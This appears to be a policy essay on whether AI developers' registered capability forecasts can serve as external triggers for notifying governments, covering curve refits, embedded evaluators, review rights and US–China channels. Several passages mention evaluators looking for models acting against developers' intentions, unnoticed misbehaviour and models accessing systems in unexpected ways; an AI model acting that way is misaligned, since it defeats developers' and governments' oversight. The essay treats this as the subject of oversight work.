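Suppose trial models trained with 1/1,000, 1/100 and 1/10 of the planned compute solved 8%, 16% and 27% of the cyber tasks. An outsider can fit the direct formula, −log(score) = aC^(−k), to these results. The fit gives an exponent k of about 0.14 and a predicted score of 39% for the full run, so the developer seems to have been honest in registering a median of 40%.

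The outsider can also work out the exponent each limit would require. To get from 27% to 55% with ten times the compute, the model would need an exponent of 0.34 over that last step, more than twice the fitted value. A limit of 55% is generous, but a short test and a changed training method could justify it. A limit of 85% would need an exponent of about 0.91, more than six times the fitted value, and the developer should have to explain what would cause such a jump.

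The developer can still influence this check by leaving out trial runs that improved slowly or by tuning its smallest models badly. If bad tuning had lowered the two smallest models' scores from 8% and 16% of the tasks to 2% and 9%, the same calculation would predict 46% for the full run. An outsider with the code and data could catch this by retraining the smallest model, at a thousandth of the cost of the full run. But if every trial model scores zero, outsiders have no curve to refit.

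OpenAI recently published some of the data that such a check would use. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss (which he calls log-perplexity) of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

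OpenAI's publication of these losses is a real gain in openness, but it includes no capability forecast that outsiders could check. OpenAI also gave no compute figures, so outsiders can't refit a scaling law. The losses also don't reflect a great deal of progress. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, which suggests that most of the gains between them came from post-training and reasoning.

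Other companies may be able to supply the same kind of figure. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same evaluation data, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). But Microsoft's AI chief said that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

### Evaluators inside the companies

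An outside evaluator embedded in the company could look for all three hidden facts. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed such evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The two companies have since made very different arrangements.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what was redacted. By contrast, METR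 did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to disclose its findings, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* denied that this work amounted to an audit.

With this access, METR's team could probably find an internal forecast, see how thoroughly staff had tested a model and compare the reported score with the original records. Anthropic has not announced that METR will do this for capability forecasts. It withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture (design) of its models. The architecture matters because changing it between the trial runs and the large run can make the fitted curve useless. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify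 it.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access or less independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

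OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four work mainly on alignment and monitoring, meaning whether models act against their developers' intentions and whether anyone would notice. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to versions of the model saved during training.
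- Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

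Saved model versions are the most useful part of METR's access for checking forecasts, because an evaluator could test each version to see when an ability appeared. But METR's task is to look for misbehaviour, and a model can be far better at hacking than its developer forecast without misbehaving.

The restrictions would also make it hard to look for a second, hidden forecast. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and may withhold information to protect its intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI says its procedures balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and four months is much longer than outsiders usually get. When METR and another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI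 agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Evaluators searching a company's messages for an earlier forecast would face the same difficulty.

### Reviewers, auditors and staff

Outsiders can also check Anthropic's claims against its Risk Reports, which explain the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a full external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully assess Anthropic's conclusions. For now, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

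Anthropic decides whether a report meets these conditions. A model that scored far above forecast on hacking but couldn't speed up AI research that much would not require a review.

When a review takes place, its terms are fairly strong. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and receives a version with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days on its reasoning and on whether its redactions are justified. The reviewer can't disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

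METR has published reviews more often than the policy seems to require. It reviewed one section of the February 2026 report in May and two sections of the August report in October and November. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages missing from the public version of the February report, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this kind of access could check a forecast against trial results and publish a conclusion without publishing the data. But the reports don't have to contain a capability forecast, so METR reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about risk.

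At the White House in late September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed a voluntary accord on outside scrutiny. It encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which also reported that nobody had settled how to fund outside evaluators, how much access to give them or whom they should report to. In a statement quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, which it describes as independent assessments of its "safety controls". An auditor could meet that description by examining a company's security and monitoring, without asking what the company had expected its model to do.

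Employees are most likely to know if a registered forecast differs from the one their company uses. Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients and promises protection from retaliation. The policy also gives the full Risk Reports to staff with regular clearance, so many people could notice a false statement. If a company shared its registered forecasts as widely, the engineers who made the trial runs could check whether the numbers matched their own. But Anthropic's reporting process covers violations of the policy, so staff could use it to report a loose forecast only if the policy required honest forecasts.

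Staff may also be afraid to speak to outsiders. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, an employee with evidence of a second forecast now has reason to hesitate before showing it to an evaluator.

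### Why developers want to keep forecasts secret

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep a forecast confidential. The planned compute shows rivals roughly when new chips will arrive. The slope of a scaling law shows how much the company gains from each increase in compute, and therefore how good its methods are. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes pretraining figures as closely guarded trade secrets, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

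Evaluators often need the information that AI companies want to protect. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes over redactions.

Forecasts could also move markets. If a publicly traded developer published a forecast of a much stronger model, its shares might rise, and shares in a software company whose products the model could replace might fall. Even if the forecast were sealed, officials or evaluators who had seen it could use it for insider trading.

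Outside evaluators can leak information too. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally carry know-how from one to another, and that certain detailed outputs can reveal a model's size and design. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its researchers can see test transcripts only from models they have permission to view. METR's team embedded at Anthropic also keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects.

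These are good arguments against publishing a full forecast before training, but they are much weaker against disclosing less, or disclosing it later. A developer could release the following at little cost:

- a hash and a run number before training, which reveal only that a run is coming
- the test conditions, including the tools and the number of attempts
- a yes-or-no statement after the test on whether each result exceeded its limit
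- the trial results, with compute given only as a fraction of the planned total
- the full forecast a year or so later, when the plans behind it are out of date

The fractions are enough to refit the curve, because the formula gives the same prediction whatever units compute is measured in. But they also reveal how fast the model improves with compute, so a developer might prefer to give the trial results only to a reviewer, who would publish a judgement on the limit.

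A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could in principle replace part of that reviewer's work. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before companies can use them reliably on large computations, but fitting a curve to a few trial results is a small computation. The proof would show that the limit follows from the numbers the developer entered. Somebody would still have to confirm that those numbers came from real trial runs.

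### What an outsider could confirm by the end of 2026

If a developer published its limit and the test, outsiders could prove that some models exceeded their limits. For example, if the limit were 55%, a score of 62% on the released model under the registered conditions would show that the model exceeded it, allowing for chance. A score of 50% would be much weaker evidence that the model stayed within the limit, because the public version may refuse hacking tasks that the developer's internal version would attempt. Outside testing before release helps somewhat. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

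A developer could also let outsiders confirm the date of a forecast by publishing a hash of it. This requires no new law or technology, but no leading developer appears to have done it for a forecast of a dangerous capability.

METR could probably investigate whether a limit was reasonable and whether staff tested the model properly at Anthropic, if the two organizations agreed to add those questions to METR's work. OpenAI's assessors have a narrower task and less freedom to look for evidence. At a company with no outside evaluators, the public would have to trust the developer on both questions.

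For models that a company uses only internally, the public also has to trust that the company ran the test and reported the true score, unless an evaluator has seen the records and kept the right to publish. Outsiders cannot yet confirm that a registered forecast was the only one for its run, because no complete list of large training runs exists to compare it with. No document can fully prove what the developer believed. An internal forecast that contradicts the registered one would be good evidence of dishonesty, but failing to find one shows little if the company chose which files and staff the evaluator could see.

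## Trigger designs that use a developer's forecast

Because outsiders can't be sure what a developer really believed, a government that writes an external trigger has to decide how much weight to give the developer's registered forecast. It could rely on that forecast alone, let an outside body approve or adjust it, combine it with an independent forecast, or ignore it and use fixed capability thresholds.

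### Four ways to define an alarm

Relying on the developer's forecast alone requires the least from the government, which needs only a register of forecasts and a test result. It doesn't have to employ forecasters, and nobody has to agree on which level of ability is dangerous. The developer also knows its data and trial runs better than anyone, so a result above an honest limit is good evidence that the developer has misunderstood its own system. The design works best when a notice places little burden on the developer, because the developer then has little reason to register a loose limit.

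An outside body that reviews the developer's limit could keep most of this knowledge in use and remove much of the developer's freedom to misuse it. If the trial runs suggest a score of about 40% on the cyber tasks, a reviewer who has seen them can refuse a limit of 80%. The reviewer can also raise a limit that is too low. But the body would need trial data and skilled staff. If every small model fails the test, the body has no better basis for a limit than the developer.

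Under a third design, the government uses the lower of the developer's limit and an independent one. Suppose a forecaster who knows only public results expects a score of 38%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The independent 95% limit is then about 58%, and a developer gains nothing by registering 80% instead of 58%. The developer's forecast still matters when the developer expects a lower score than outsiders do. If it plans a small, cheap model and registers a limit of 30%, a score of 45% is a surprise by its own limit but not by the independent one. This design produces somewhat more false alarms. If both limits are well judged, the chance that a result exceeds at least one of them is between 5% and 10%. Setting each at 97.5% brings that chance back to 5% or less.

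The independent forecast could come from the pooled forecast that signatories of the EU Code have discussed, or from the AI forecasters that Abaluck proposes. He would first test the AI forecasters on outcomes that arrive often, such as the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and this design needs the same kind of forecast. In his analysis of a public forecasting contest, the best AI models are now about as accurate as the median member of the public, but less accurate than people with a proven forecasting record. He says tests are still needed to show whether access to a company's internal data would make up the difference.

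With fixed thresholds alone, the government sets a level, such as 60% of the cyber tasks, and any model that reaches it triggers a notice, whether or not anyone expected it. The trigger doesn't use a forecast, so the developer can't loosen one to avoid a notice. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that if-then commitments, in which a company promises a specific safeguard if a model shows a specific ability, partly avoid relying on prediction. Some company policies already work this way. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Google DeepMind promised to share information with the authorities when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels, and Anthropic had a similar commitment for models that need more than its second level of security.

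Choosing the number for a fixed threshold is difficult. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only one of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI research, had a fairly precise quantitative definition, and that Anthropic had not explained how it would measure that one. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities. A fixed threshold also misses large jumps on either side of it. If the threshold is 60%, a jump from 15% to 55% does not trigger it, and once all of a developer's models score above 60%, a jump from 65% to 95% is treated like any other result.

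### The designs in four cases

In the table, the independent limit is 58% and the fixed threshold is 60%. The model scores 62% in the first three cases, so it is equally dangerous in all of them.

| Case | Developer's limit alone | Limit approved or adjusted by an outside body | Lower of the developer's and the independent limit | Fixed threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest developer, real jump (limit 55%, score 62%) | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
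| Loose developer, real jump (limit 80%, score 62%) | No alarm | Alarm, if the body cuts the limit below 62% | Alarm | Alarm |
| Honest developer, dangerous but foreseen gain (median 62%, limit 77%, score 62%) | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm, unless the independent forecaster also foresaw the gain | Alarm |
| Developer that forecasts too low (limit 45%, score 50%) | False alarm | No alarm, if the body raises the limit to 55% | False alarm | No alarm |

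The fixed threshold is right every time, but partly because 60% happens to suit these cases. A threshold of 70% would miss both real jumps.

False alarms from low forecasts are the least worrying failure. A government that receives one can see that a score of 50% is unremarkable and ask the developer to forecast better. The scoring rule described earlier would also penalize the developer by 0.95 for each of the five points above its limit. Many false alarms would be a problem, though, because officials would start to ignore real alarms.

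### When the developer sees the danger coming

The third case is the most serious for a trigger based on surprise. The developer expected its model to solve 62% of the tasks, and it did. The developer registered an honest forecast, and the outside body was right to approve it. But because the result matched the forecast, nobody receives a notice about a dangerous model.

Better forecasting makes this worse. Suppose a developer trains four models in a row that solve 40%, 62%, 80% and 95% of the tasks, and forecasts each score to within a few points. No score exceeds its limit, so the developer never sends a notice, even though its last model solves nearly every task. The government could infer that the developer understands its models, which is useful, but it would probably rather have heard about the models themselves. Similarly, if OpenAI had registered a forecast for Astra that allowed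 for Critical cyber capability, Astra would not have exceeded it, but governments would still have wanted to know that a model could break into well-protected systems without human help.

A fixed threshold catches such a model once someone has tested it. A rule could provide an earlier warning by requiring a developer to send a notice whenever it forecasts at least, say, a 20% chance that a planned model will reach the threshold. In the third case, the developer's forecast implies a chance of about 59%, so the developer would have to send the notice before training began.

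Abaluck's tripwire is similar, except that outside forecasters estimate the chance of a harmful event. One of his examples is the chance that a future OpenAI model, released without stronger biological safeguards, contributes to an incident that kills at least a million people by a set date. He prefers forecasts to thresholds because a model may cross a measured threshold only after a dangerous change in some ability that nobody was measuring. This is a good reason to want forecasts of harm, but such disasters are too rare to check the probabilities directly against experience, while forecasts of test scores are much easier to check.

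A notice that depends on a high forecast gives the developer a reason to forecast low. Suppose a developer really expects 62%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. To lower the stated chance of reaching 60% to 20% without changing the standard deviation, it has to register a median of about 52% and a limit of about 67%. This raises its chance of exceeding the limit, and so setting off the other alarm, from 5% to 28%.

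The developer can do better by pretending to be very uncertain. A median of 43% with a standard deviation of 20 points also gives a 20% chance of reaching 60%, but the limit is now about 76%, which the developer has only a 6% chance of exceeding. This forecast avoids both kinds of notice. Unless a reviewer rejects the claimed uncertainty, only a threshold on the measured score will catch the model.

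### What a government can infer from an alarm or its absence

Even a limit set too high is useful, because a result that exceeds it must be very unusual, though the government can learn almost nothing from a result below it.

As a rough example, suppose one training run in ten produces a real jump. Without a jump, scores follow the developer's honest forecast, a bell curve with a median of 40% and a 95% limit of 55%. After a jump, they centre on 65% with a standard deviation of 12 points.

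| Registered limit | Chance of an alarm after a jump | Chance of an alarm without a jump | Chance of a jump, given an alarm | Chance of a jump, given no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (honest) | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2% |
| 80% (loose) | 11% | under 0.001% | over 99% | 9% |

The government started with a 10% chance of a jump. When the limit is honest, the absence of an alarm is reassuring because it lowers that chance to about 2%. When the limit is loose, the chance falls only to 9%. An alarm is informative under both limits, but more so under the loose one, where it raises the chance of a jump to over 99%. That figure depends on the thin tail of the bell curve. With the fat-tailed curve used earlier, it is about 74%, still higher than for the honest limit.

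A government usually can't tell which kind of limit it has received. It can still take an alarm seriously, because a jump is the more likely explanation in both rows. But it can't rely on the absence of an alarm, because the remaining chance of a jump could be 2% or 9%.

A score may also exceed the forecast because the model saw the test questions during training, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench, or because the testers used better tools than the developer had assumed. The notice should therefore describe the score as unexpected, and someone should then check whether the model really has the ability the score suggests.

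### Adding alarms without cancelling any

This asymmetry supports a rule under which the developer's forecast can add a reason to send a notice but never remove one. The developer would have to send a notice if the model reached the fixed threshold or exceeded either the independent limit or the developer's own limit. If the developer registered a limit of 100%, the government would be no worse off than if it had never asked for a forecast.

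A rule that allowed cancellation would be much easier to exploit. Suppose a developer could skip the notice for a model above the 60% threshold by showing that it had foreseen the result. If it had registered a limit of 80%, it would not have to give notice for the score of 62%. The forecast would therefore weaken the fixed threshold and give the developer a new reason to set its limit high.

Under the add-only rule, a developer has no reason to register a limit below 100%, since a lower limit can only require it to send more notices. The rule therefore also needs a penalty for inaccurate limits or a reviewer who can reject them. Without either, only developers that set honest limits would send extra notices.

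Another objection is that the rule produces notices about gains that the developer planned and prepared for. A few unnecessary notices do little harm if each is a short confidential message, but if each delays a release by three months, the add-only rule would be expensive and developers would fight it.

The forecast can still help governments interpret a notice. A developer could report that its model scored 62%, above the threshold of 60%, and that it had registered a forecast with a median of 62% and an upper limit of 77%. The government would have some reason to think that the developer had designed its safeguards for a model this strong. A developer that forecasts loosely could attach the same explanation, so governments should give it little weight unless someone has checked the forecast against the trial runs.

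### What companies would tell their own government

Before one state can notify another, a company has to tell its own government. Published proposals for this first step mostly cover plans and results. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers describe their current and upcoming training runs, including the model's architecture, compute and data, and report evidence of dangerous abilities such as hacking or deception. Developers would also report the uses they anticipate for a model, but not the abilities they expect it to have. A developer could add a forecast limit to its description of an upcoming run with little extra work.

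In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on large training runs. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, came closer to the idea of surprise when it asked for extra reports between the quarterly ones, in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, because the regular schedule might miss rapid breakthroughs. The summary of its recommendations doesn't define a rapid breakthrough. One possible definition is a capability gain that exceeds a registered limit.

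In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado found that some legal thresholds are hard to apply under time pressure, and suggested that measurable substitutes could be defined before an incident occurs. A forecast limit could be such a substitute, because it is measurable and exists before the result. Gomez and Machado also stress that a trigger works only if whoever applies it has the necessary data. For a forecast-based trigger, this means the limit, the score and the test conditions.

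In the United States, the government still has little power to demand this information. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an early-warning system for AI that would begin with a voluntary pilot, because CAISI has no mandate to require incident reports. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed in early December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Some of these controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Those controls address a model's behavior, and the announced milestones include no capability forecasts.

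No law, code or agreement now in force appears to use a developer's capability forecast as an external trigger. Under the EU Code, a wrong timeline estimate doesn't lead to a notice. The notice under Article 52 of the AI Act can depend on a forecast, but only a forecast of compute.

### What governments would tell each other

A government that receives a notice has to decide whether to warn another state. The other state usually can't see the trial runs, the registered forecast or what the company told its own government.

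Each step loses some warnings. Suppose that an honest limit catches 80% of jumps, as in the table, that companies report 80% of their exceedances, and that their government passes on half of the reports. The other state would then be told of only 32% of jumps, or about 4% if the limits are loose. A foreign government that put the chance of a jump at 10% and then heard nothing would lower its estimate to about 7% if the limits were honest, and would barely change it if they were loose. The shares are invented, but any realistic ones would make silence between states weaker evidence than silence from a company.

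Governments have their own reasons to withhold notices of surprising capability gains. If a notice said that an American model was unexpectedly good at hacking, China would learn how far ahead the United States is and might speed up its own work. The notice would also warn China to repair systems that US intelligence agencies might want to enter. The National Security Agency runs the voluntary testing of models before release under a June 2026 executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That agency conducts electronic spying, so some of the officials who hear first about a strong hacking model may have the most reason to keep it secret.

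Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategy work, gave similar advice at a conference in November. She urged American negotiators to consider what information they could expect from China in return for what they shared. A government might also exaggerate a gain to intimidate a rival, so a message from another state is weaker evidence than a verified notice from a company.

The two governments may not be surprised by the same things either. If an American developer expects a score of 62% and gets it, neither the company nor Washington is surprised, but officials in Beijing who expected 40% would be. They might suspect that the United States had hidden a breakthrough. A fixed threshold would produce a message in this case, while a trigger that depends on the developer's surprise would not. Two governments can also agree on a fixed threshold without revealing their forecasts.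 They would still need comparable tests, which are difficult to arrange for hacking because a good set of exercises reveals what its owner knows about attacking computers.

### The US–China channel

The September 2026 agreement did not settle any of this. In the Chinese version, the two countries agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House version used almost the same words but wrote "SI", for "super intelligence" (both are quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither version defines an incident. According to EconoTimes, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way for either government to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models.

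The governments had also planned a further exchange on AI by November. Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Sharing these practices could have been a first step towards comparable tests.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that the main result on AI was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human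 control. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a working channel, a threshold for using it or a separate session of the AI dialogue.

The channel that Elmgren and Koh recommend in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* would be poorly suited to reporting an unexpected capability gain. Their definition of an incident requires danger to life or property. They would also exclude intelligence exchange, and news of what a rival's unreleased model can do is close to intelligence. These limits are sensible for a crisis line, since the existing lines have been unreliable even in plain emergencies. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision of two military aircraft near Hainan.

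Other proposals for contact between governments also leave out capability gains. *Incident reporting*, for example, proposes giving governments 48 hours to report an AI incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost more than $200,000 or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. A model that exceeded its developer's forecast in a laboratory would meet none of these conditions.

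Regular meetings may suit this kind of news better than a hotline, since a model that has just finished training often stays inside the company for weeks. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue based on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also favours frequent contact between technical experts, who would share information on assessing and reducing model risks without bargaining over it.

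Experts at such meetings could begin by telling each other which agreed capability thresholds their countries' models had reached since the last meeting. That would reveal no training plans or forecasts. They could later add whether the developer had expected each result, but the other side could not check the answer.
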